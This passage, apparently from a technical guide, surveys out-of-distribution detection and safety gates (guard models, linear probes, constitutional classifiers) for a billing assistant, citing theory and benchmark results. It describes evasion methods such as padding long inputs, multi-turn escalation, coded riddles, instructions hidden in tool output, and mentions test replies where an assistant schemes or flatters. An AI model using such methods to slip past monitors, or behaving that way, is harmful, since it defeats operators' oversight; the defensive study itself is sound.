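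Text technically meets the first condition, since a language model reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This doesn't help a company in practice, because it can test only a tiny share of the plausible questions.

### A more optimistic reply

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, given that detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, a developer can calculate before collecting data how many examples will be enough in every case. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distributions, so the developer can't calculate it in advance.

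| What the developer assumes | Uniformly learnable? | Non-uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside don't overlap | No | No |
| There is a gap of known width between them | Only with a known limit on the size of the familiar region | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually | Only with a known limit on the size of the familiar region | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
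| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density, so none of their probability sits on the edge | No, in two or more dimensions | Yes |

Under the weaker definition, the answer therefore changes from "no" to "yes" for convex regions whose inputs have a density, and the results in the second and third rows no longer require a size limit.

In the second row, where the gap has width τ, the detector accepts any prompt within τ of a familiar example. No outside prompt can be that close, so the only remaining errors are false alarms. The developer can measure how often these occur on fresh familiar examples and keep collecting examples until they are rare. The third row works for a similar reason. The outside density must be zero throughout the familiar region and can't jump, so there can't be much outside probability just beyond the edge. This result is useful because Fang and colleagues had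 left open the question of detecting outside inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri's reply strengthens the negative result in the first row. They show that even non-uniform learnability isn't guaranteed when familiar and outside inputs don't overlap, and they disprove a conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough when a perfect rule exists. Their counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. Each familiar example eliminates only its own number as the exception, so infinitely many candidates remain. They also prove that no learner can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) across all non-overlapping cases, where α is the share of traffic from outside. If that share is 2%, the lower bound is 1.96%, compared with a risk of 2% without any gate.

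The positive results may not help the billing company much. It would have to know τ, and nobody can measure that gap without seeing what is on the other side. It might also need an enormous number of examples. Covering a cube one unit wide with cells a tenth of a unit wide takes 10 cells in one dimension and 10²⁰ in twenty. Real prompts probably occupy a small part of such a space, but the company doesn't know how small. Garov and Chaudhuri say their results don't fully explain why detectors succeed in practice. They suspect this is partly because the theory covers the worst case, whereas nobody picks benchmarks to defeat a particular detector. That explanation is less reassuring for a deployed model, because attackers do try to defeat its gate.

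### What unlabelled traffic adds

The company will also have logs of real traffic, which contain familiar and outside prompts without labels. These can help a great deal. Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has familiar examples plus an unlabelled pool that covers real traffic, in the sense that for any set S of prompts,

share of traffic in S ≤ (1/σ) × (share of the pool in S)^(1/q)

for known constants σ and q. If half the pool resembles real traffic and the other half is junk, no kind of prompt can be more than twice as common in traffic as in the pool, so the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. Every set of rules with a finite VC dimension then becomes learnable, including the straight lines that were impossible before. Intuitively, the pool shows where prompts fall in general, so the learner no longer has to treat every direction as equally dangerous. The result still requires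 that one of the rules draws the boundary exactly right, which excludes overlap.

Learning from logs still requires assumptions. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs two situations that produce identical unlabelled traffic but require different behaviour from a detector. Suppose a new cluster of prompts appears in the billing company's logs. It might come from ordinary customers who have changed their wording after a price rise, or from people using the assistant for something else. If both would produce the same logs, the company needs labels or a further assumption to tell them apart.

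### Knowing which way the outside lies

The bell curves show what such an assumption is worth. Suppose the company accepts a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | What it flags | Share of outside inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, built for a shift to the right | Values above 1.645 | 64% |
| One feature, direction unknown | Values more than 1.96 from 0, either way | 52% |
| 100 features, total distance | Sum of squares above about 124 | 9% |

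The second detector loses some recall because it uses half its allowed false alarms on the left tail, where there are almost no outside inputs. In the third row, the same shift affects one of 100 independent features, and the detector sums the squares of all 100. For familiar inputs the sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the shift raises the average by only 4. The signal is as strong as before, so a developer who knew which feature to read, and in which direction, would still catch 64% of outside inputs.

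Li and colleagues use the same two curves to show that a model that fits familiar data better can be a worse detector. Suppose a developer models the familiar inputs as N(μ,1) and flags whatever is unlikely under that model. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.86. As μ moves far to the left, the model fits the familiar data worse, but the detector ends up scoring inputs by how large they are, and its AUROC rises to 0.92. If the outside inputs were centred on −2, the same change would reduce the AUROC to 0.08. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real image classifier. As they moved from an accurate estimate of how its features vary together to a cruder one, the fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of one set of outside images steadily improved.

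### Distance and uncertainty are not membership

They argue more broadly that the usual detectors measure the wrong quantity. Some measure how far an input's features (the network's internal activations) lie from those of familiar inputs. Others measure how uncertain the network is about which label to choose. Both quantities may correlate with the probability that the input came from another distribution, but neither is that probability.

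To find out how much this matters, Li and colleagues took four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and three sets of outside images. For each pairing, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given examples of both familiar and outside features, to estimate the best that any detector could do with those features. On the harder outside sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. With the largest model they tried, its AUROC was still more than 0.05 below the perfect score of 1. They call this error irreducible, which is a bit strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

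A larger part of the error often came from features that were irrelevant to the distinction. The researchers found the directions in which familiar and outside features, taken together, vary most. They kept the number of directions that performed best (between 32 and 256) and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required the outside images, and the 32 directions that helped to detect one outside set made detection worse on the other two. This is similar to the 100-feature problem, except that the useful features depend on the outside set.

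Sometimes a model lacks the features needed to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The researchers trained a small network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then gave it images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

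A classifier's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A photograph that contains several objects can make a classifier unsure which label to choose, even if it comes from the familiar collection, while a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled many dogs as trucks. Across 14 classifiers and the three outside sets, the most commonly used confidence score missed 66.5% of outside images at a 5% false-positive rate. Estimating the uncertainty that comes from limited training data didn't solve the problem either. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and in Li and colleagues' test the detector got worse as the uncertainty shrank.

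### From image classifiers to language models

The theorems apply to both pictures and text. Overlap is at least as likely in text as in pictures, and the question about late fees is an example. Irrelevant features are very likely a problem for text too, since a language model's activations contain thousands of numbers, most of which will have nothing to do with any particular shift.

The result about dogs applies less well to language models. That network had learned only what it needed to separate three classes, whereas a language model has learned to predict text on nearly every subject and probably represents a billing question differently from a legal one. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that image classifiers that had first trained on a larger collection that included the outside images detected those images much better, with almost no change in accuracy on the familiar ones. A language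 model is therefore more likely to contain the information needed to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but the detector still has to extract it.

A model that writes text can be very uncertain about the next token even when the input is familiar, because a request such as one for a poem has thousands of good first words. Error rates from image classifiers therefore won't transfer to these models, though uncertainty caused by unfamiliar input can still be confused with uncertainty caused by having several plausible answers. Li and colleagues also tested BART, an older language model, after training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a 5% false-positive rate, four uncertainty scores caught 12–17% of examples adapted from a question-answering dataset, but only 4–5% of examples from a similar dataset based on image captions, about what random flagging would catch.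 The caption result is less alarming than it looks, because the captions involve the same task and BART may well have handled them correctly.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors fitted only to familiar data with a linear classifier that also saw labelled outside examples. In one test, RoBERTa, another older language model, learned to sort posts from online discussion groups, with posts about Mac hardware as the outside class. The detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, and the linear classifier had 0.88. The gap was smaller in another test, which used a collection of documents with memos as the outside class. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.94 there, and the linear classifier scored 0.99.

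Balachandran found the memo result only after correcting a mistake in the original benchmark, which treated memos as outside but left them in the reference set. One detector's AUROC was 0.33, well below chance, and rose to 0.91 after he removed the memos and retrained the model. The billing company could easily make the same mistake by building its reference set from unfiltered logs, and the prompts it wants to flag may then look familiar to the detector.

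Labelled outside examples help most with prompts that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "outside" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outside but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

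## Choosing what the gate reads: one message, the whole context or the reply as well

The company has to decide how much of the billing assistant's input to send to the gate, because a detector can use only what it receives. Before replying, the assistant may read a system prompt, a dozen earlier messages, an uploaded invoice and the output of a lookup tool. The company can also let the gate read the reply.

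| What the gate reads | What it can catch | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| **The latest message** | A plain harmful request | A request that builds up over several messages |
| **The whole conversation** | Gradual escalation | Instructions hidden in an invoice or a tool's output |
| **Documents and tool output as well** | Hidden instructions and unusual combinations | A bad reply to an ordinary prompt |
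| **The reply as well** | Bad replies, and disguised requests that the reply spells out | A request split between two accounts |

### From one message to the whole conversation

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests the narrowest kind of gate, which reads a single string and has no access to earlier requests or the reply. Such a gate takes little compute and is easy to test, but it can't determine whether a message like "Now do the same for the second one" refers to an invoice or a poison.

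Commercial products let the operator choose. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, part of a gateway manual, describes settings that control whether the gate reads the latest turn or all messages, whose messages it reads, and how many, counting back from the newest. With that limit set to eight, the gate does not read the first message of a nine-message conversation. API7 recommends a limit that covers the longest history the operator needs to check, especially if a client can send an existing conversation that the gateway has never screened.

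Reading the whole conversation makes gradual attacks visible, but they're still hard to catch. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google team wrote synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become openly malicious over several turns. Used as a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of them, compared with 8.6% of short attacks. It also flagged 19.7% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. One linear probe missed only 5.4% of the gradual attacks, but it flagged 75.4% of the harmless conversations.

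### Familiar pieces in an unfamiliar whole

A gate could check every message and document separately and still admit a context that nobody has assessed as a whole. This matters because a language model learns from the text in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If it reads several questions with answers in one style, it tends to answer the next question in the same style. For example, a customer might paste in forty billing questions with sample answers. Each example could pass as ordinary billing text, but if all forty answers grant a refund without an invoice check, the assistant may start doing the same.

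*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in a model's stated belief as a difference between p(y | x, c) and p(y | x, ∅). The first is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x after accumulating context c, and the second is the same probability with an empty context. The definition covers shifts caused by ordinary reading and research as well as by deliberate persuasion. A developer who tests each question only in an empty context measures p(y | x, ∅) and cannot detect the shift.

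The arrangement of a context can matter as much as its content. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put sets of eight pieces of risky financial advice into the context, either as questions an assistant had already answered or as excerpts from documents. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro questions mostly unrelated to finance. Fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned after the documents, and the share was 30 percentage points higher after the answered questions. The gap was 31.6 points for advice on extreme sports, and even false beliefs, which the researchers included as a non-harmful comparison, gave a gap of 16.4 points.

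A gate that strips out the formatting and reads only the advice would give both contexts nearly the same score. One added instruction can also change the effect of a document. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the style of the financial documents, the share of misaligned responses rose from 0% to 68%. The results depend heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 mostly didn't follow the pattern when it arrived as tool output, while Gemini followed it from either source, and several other frontier models showed no gap between answered questions and documents. The gate therefore needs a record of who supplied each piece of text, and a developer can't assume that one model's results apply to another.

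Ordinary conversation can have a large effect too. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 414 tasks in coding, mathematics, database queries and tool use. When the user explained a task over several messages instead of in one, mean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. It fell to 51.0% if the user also clarified a requirement without changing it, and to 47.4% if the user suggested a change and then withdrew it. In this last case, the new errors often contained the withdrawn suggestion.

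These are failures of competence rather than safety, and they vary by task. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped only from 96% to 93% on coding, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Still, if the billing company measured its failure rate on single questions, that figure may be far below the rate for a customer who takes six messages to explain her problem. None of her messages is suspicious on its own, so the gate would have to recognise that the company hasn't tested conversations of that length or shape.

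Length alone can also change how often a model refuses. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave harmful tasks to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by about half according to the main text. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

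Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm, since Grok's score on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues used only the easiest tasks, and they reached most of the models through an outside provider that may have applied its own filters. But because refusal rates shifted in opposite directions, a developer can't treat the rate on short prompts as a cautious estimate for long ones.

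### Long inputs and short windows

Guard models, too, do worse on long inputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them on harmful passages surrounded by harmless Wikipedia text. Average recall fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at about 32,000 words, mostly because the harmless text diluted the harmful passage. When the researchers filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. The drop also varied widely between models, with WildGuard's recall falling from 86% to 0.1% and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's from 84% to 69%.

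A guard model is a language model, so it can also learn the wrong behaviour from the context. One attack in the same tests puts many examples of harmful exchanges before the real request. On these prompts, 88% of the outputs from a guard called YuFeng-XGuard weren't valid verdicts, and the researchers attribute this to the examples.

Averaging causes a similar problem in probes, because many harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. As an invented example, suppose a probe gives +10 to each of 100 harmful tokens and −1 to each harmless one, and the gate flags any prompt with an average above 0. If the prompt also has 900 harmless tokens, the average is +0.1 and the gate flags it, but with 99,900 the average falls to about −0.99 and the prompt gets through. In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

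A probe can use its highest score instead of its average, but a long harmless prompt gives it many more chances of a stray high score. One such probe caught every long attack, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82% on long ones. Google got much better results with a probe that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although the team had trained it only on short prompts. Training a different probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

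Some classifiers can't read a long input all at once. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that if a developer cuts the input to fit, an attacker can add filler until the harmful part is cut off. The paper's guard model, HaloGuard, instead reads overlapping windows of 4,096 tokens, each starting 2,048 tokens after the one before, and flags the input if any window looks unsafe. A 10,000-token input takes about four passes. Chen, Wu and Hu split long inputs into chunks of 64 to 512 words, which raised the average recall of six guards from 65% to 81% on attacks that bury a harmful request in harmless text.

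Splitting an input also multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If each chunk has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, the gate flags a harmless document of n chunks with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, so the gate flags about one harmless document in 20. To get back to 0.1% per document, the company would need a rate of about 0.002% per chunk. It would have to raise the threshold, which would lower recall.

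Errors within one document are unlikely to be independent. If one chapter of a pharmacology textbook sets off the gate, other chapters probably will too, so the false alarms fall on fewer documents. The false-alarm rate for 50-chunk documents could be from 0.1% to 5%, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated. The company can measure this rate by running the gate on whole harmless documents of the lengths its customers upload.

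Chunks also separate a passage from the text that explains it. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, gives the example of "How can I kill a child", which may be about stopping a child process in a conversation about operating systems. And if an attacker spreads a request over 20,000 tokens, no 4,096-token window contains all of it.

A classifier's input format also limits what it can screen. Fomin (2026) notes in *When Benchmarks Lie* that the classifiers Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard accept only text and can't represent a tool schema, which describes the tools a model can call and the inputs they take. In one attack from Fomin's collection, a shopping tool returns a product description that contains a request to email the user's search history to a stranger. Read on its own, that text could be an ordinary request from the user. It's an attack because it came from a tool, and it's dangerous only if the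 model can send email. Probes avoid part of this problem by reading the activations of a model that has already processed the roles and tools. Fomin's probes did better than both classifiers on attacks of this kind at matched false-positive rates.

### Letting the gate read the reply

A gate that reads the whole context but not the reply can't distinguish a good reply from a bad one to the same prompt. Feng and colleagues built three test sets that pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies, in which the assistant schemes, flatters the user to an extreme or tries to control what the user does. The prompts come from the same distribution as the training data, so an input-only gate has nothing unusual to detect. When the guard model also read the replies, it caught 37% of the scheming, 50% of the flattery and 83% of the controlling replies at a 1% false-positive rate.

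A reply can also reveal what the prompt was asking for. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and Cunningham and colleagues describe how attackers exploited this separation. In one example, the attacker disguises a request for hydrochloric acid as a riddle about "winter's breath". The model's answer uses the same code words, so a classifier that reads it without the riddle finds nothing wrong. In another, the attacker scatters the words of a request across the functions of a program. The prompt classifier may miss the request, but the model has to put it back together to answer it, and the result often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

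The exchange classifier, which replaced the two separate ones, first evaluates the prompt alone. Once the model starts writing, the classifier evaluates each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the reply so far, and it can stop the reply at any point. Anthropic used its ordinary prompt classifier for this without special training. In red-team tests, attackers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than in the earlier system.

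Tint's method, PROOD, also scores the prompt and reply together, but it starts from a written label such as "impossible to answer". A language model writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that don't, then answers them all. PROOD turns each prompt and each answer into an embedding, joins the two into one vector Z, and fits a many-dimensional bell curve to each group. The score for a new exchange is

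Λ(Z) = log(p₊(Z) / p₋(Z))

where p₊ is the density under the curve for matching exchanges and p₋ the density under the other one. This is the same kind of ratio as in the earlier example of two bell curves, and the label specifies what the outside data look like. Despite the "OOD" in its name, PROOD is therefore closer to a prompt classifier with synthetic training data. It recomputes the score after each token of the reply and decides as soon as the implied probability of a match rises above 99% or falls below 1%. If neither happens within 20 tokens, it accepts the prompt.

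On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.871 for a similar older method that reads only the prompt. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Tint suggests that the replies helped because junk text obscured only the prompts. The two methods also use different scoring rules, but when Tint applied the older method's rule, apparently to prompts and replies together, F1 was 0.922, so most of the improvement probably came from the replies. Attackers could probably get around the 20-token limit by asking the model to begin with a paragraph of pleasantries.

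### When the prompt is enough and what waiting costs

Checking only the input is enough when the decision doesn't depend on what the model would answer. The billing company can tell from the input that a message is in Spanish, exceeds 500 tokens or asks about tenancy law, and a plain request for a nerve-agent recipe is recognisable without the reply. Whether a context is assessed also depends only on what the model reads before it answers. A gate that enforces the boundary between assessed and unassessed contexts therefore doesn't in principle need the reply, but it does need the complete context, including who supplied each part. The reply is worth waiting for when attackers may disguise their requests, or when the model might respond badly to an ordinary one.

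Suppose the assistant writes 50 tokens a second. A gate that holds back a 500-token reply until it is complete makes the customer wait 10 seconds. Checking in batches of 25 tokens cuts the wait to half a second, but the customer may have read part of the reply before a later batch sets off the gate. That may be tolerable for the opening lines of an answer, but a tool call that issues a refund or deletes a file has to be checked in full before the software carries it out. A company could also run the check in the background, as *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests for its sliding windows. This adds no delay, but it's useful mainly for finding abuse afterwards.

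Rereading the whole exchange with each new batch of the reply can take a lot of compute. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the classifier checks a 500-token reply in 20 batches, starting again each time, it processes more than 200,000 tokens. If it stores its earlier calculations, it processes each token once, or 10,500 in all. Even with this saving, Anthropic's first exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, because it used a larger model to read the replies.

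Continuous checking takes much less computation with probes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The gate on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which starts with such a probe, adds 3.5% as much computation as the earlier system did.

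## Choosing a prompt classifier and testing it on unfamiliar data

Once the billing company knows which text its gate will read, it has to choose a prompt classifier to score that text. The main kinds differ in what they learn from, what they return and how much they cost to run.

| Type | What it reads | What it learns from | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small text classifier** | Text, often 512 tokens at a time | Labelled attacks and harmless prompts | A probability of attack | Very low |
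| **Guard model** | A conversation, often with the reply | Conversations labelled by type of harm | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | A pass through a model with billions of parameters |
| **Prompted judge** | Anything that fits in its prompt | Only its written instructions | Usually yes or no | A call to a general language model |
| **Classifier trained from written rules** | The prompt, the reply or both | Examples that a language model writes from the rules | A score | Depends on the model underneath |
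| **Linear probe** | The protected model's activations | Labelled examples run through that model | A score for each token | Almost nothing |

Most of the small classifiers are built to detect prompt injection, which is text written to override the operator's instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. The detectors from ProtectAI and Deepset are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, an older language model that analyses text but doesn't generate it.

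Guard models are larger and mostly screen for harmful content. Llama Guard 3 has versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Meta has since released Llama Guard 4. Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called ARBITER, which writes the strongest case that a request is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, compares the two, and gives a label. If a customer asks how to get out of paying a bill, the safe case might be that she wants a payment plan, and the unsafe case that she is planning fraud. If the label is "unsafe", ARBITER also lists the words that led to it. Writing out the reasoning takes time and compute, and Islam and colleagues say that earlier reasoning guards did not consistently beat guards that answer directly. They report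 that ARBITER did, with clear gains on data from outside its training set.

A prompted judge needs no training. The company writes instructions for a general language model and can change a rule by editing a sentence.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules, but the developers use these rules to produce training data. The rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) list permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each topic. The developers expand this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training). They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless requests. They then fine-tune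 a language model on all of this data.

Sharma and colleagues first tried prompted judges but preferred fine-tuning, because it let them fix a known weakness by adding examples and because a specialised model can be much cheaper to run. In automated tests on jailbreak attempts held out of training, the model refused more than 95% with the fine-tuned classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The billing company could use the same method, since its written specification is already a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

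### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads token t, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. A linear probe joins these lists into one long list ψₜ, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 to about 95%.

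Scores for single tokens are noisy, so Cunningham and colleagues average them over the latest 16 tokens during training:

average score at t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 harmless tokens score −3 each and one odd token scores +20. Without averaging, the odd token alone would trigger a gate with a threshold of 0. The average over all 16 tokens is (−45 + 20)/16, or about −1.6, which doesn't trigger the gate. Sixteen tokens in a row at +2 would trigger it. Harmful text usually produces sustained positive scores like these, while a false alarm often comes from one spike.

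In service, the probe uses a running average instead, because that requires storing only one number:

new average = a × zₜ + (1 − a) × old average

With a = 0.5, the odd token in the example would lift the average from −3 to +8.5 and trigger the gate. With a = 0.12, which is closer to a 16-token window, the average would reach only about −0.2. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests a linear probe with a = 0.5, which flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts.

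Training a probe to score each token is also difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in proportion to e raised to its average score, so a position that scores +2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe receives almost no penalty for giving the opening of a harmful conversation a low score, but a large penalty for even one confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

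The test set was about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, none of whose work was in the training data. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's mistakes were less like the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's were, so averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone.

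In Google's tests, the better type of classifier depended on the input. The team used a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Its chosen probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge and 6.2% for a simple averaged linear probe. The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the judge. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. But when a language model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Using the probe for most prompts and sending Flash the 8% with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

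A probe needs access to the protected model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an API doesn't have. Fomin suggests running a small open-weight model alongside the rented one and putting the probe on the small model.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers usually test a classifier on examples they set aside at random before training. If the training data came from ten collections, the test data came from the same ten, and the classifier may do well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. It can't do this with prompts from a company's customers, which don't come from any of those collections.

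Fomin measured how much this matters. He combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in emails and tool output, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless data included office emails and ordinary questions. He used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which meant training a linear probe on all the datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Two password datasets were so similar that he merged them, which left 17 rounds.

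A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with a random split, but 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The chance that it scored a random harmless prompt above a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC fell by 8.0 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B, although the probes on all these models scored above 0.99 on the random split. Using a larger model didn't remove the problem, since the probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached only 0.910 on held-out datasets.

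The pooled figure may slightly exaggerate the loss because it combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But the results for single datasets also got worse. On office emails, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6% when the probe was trained without emails from that collection. All those emails are harmless, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Across the six datasets with their own official test sets, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points.

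It is hard to predict which datasets a probe will perform poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet when each was held out, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of a set of attacks delivered through tool output, while one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Changing which token the probe reads helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Moving from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but cut it from 71% to 29% on a set of malicious emails.

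One likely cause is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those, knowing the source is enough to classify the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other six datasets contain both kinds of prompt, and five of them still showed an average gap of 12.5 points.

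Fomin looked for the shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. For each feature, he compared its weight in the full classifier with its weight when a dataset was missing:

retention = lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature that helps to detect attacks in general should have a retention near 1. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less. But removing all 14 changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

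He also tried seven standard remedies, none of which came close to closing it:

- Training against a second network that predicts the source dataset raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.4 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source lowered it by 1.75 points.
- Giving more weight to small datasets lowered it by 1.0 point, and a milder version by 0.5.
- Balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8 points.
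- Balancing harmful and harmless examples made no difference.
- Switching off the shortcut features, which he tried on Gemma, raised it by 0.7 points.

Removing the directions that identify a dataset raised recall on the malicious emails by 21 points but lowered recall on the tool attacks by 34, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems to help in recognising attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

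Holding out one dataset may still be too easy a test. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, so that the probe's training data included no dataset of plain harmful requests, recall on them fell from 71% to 45%. A company that expects new kinds of attack should test its classifier by holding out every dataset of one kind.

### The same product on different attacks

Fomin compared his probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and a judge built from Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's training data excluded the dataset it was tested on. The comparison is fairest at equal false-positive rates. Each column in the table shows the share of attacks caught, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

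| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4%) | Probe (0.4%) | Llama Guard 3 (3.0%) | Probe (3.0%) | Judge (4.4%) | Probe (4.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain harmful request** | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| **Jailbreak** | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| **Instructions hidden in a document or tool output** | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| **Attack through a tool** | Can't read it | 24.3% | Can't read it | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
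| **Password extraction** | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

Llama Guard caught nearly every plain harmful request but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. Prompt Guard caught every attempt to extract the password but only about a third of the harmful requests. It also caught almost twice as many hidden instructions as the probe did. Fomin writes in the paper's introduction that the probe beats both products on these attacks at equal false-positive rates, but the table supports this only for Llama Guard.

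The two detectors based on DeBERTa failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's caught 8% of hidden instructions and none of the harmful requests, while flagging 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught almost everything but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

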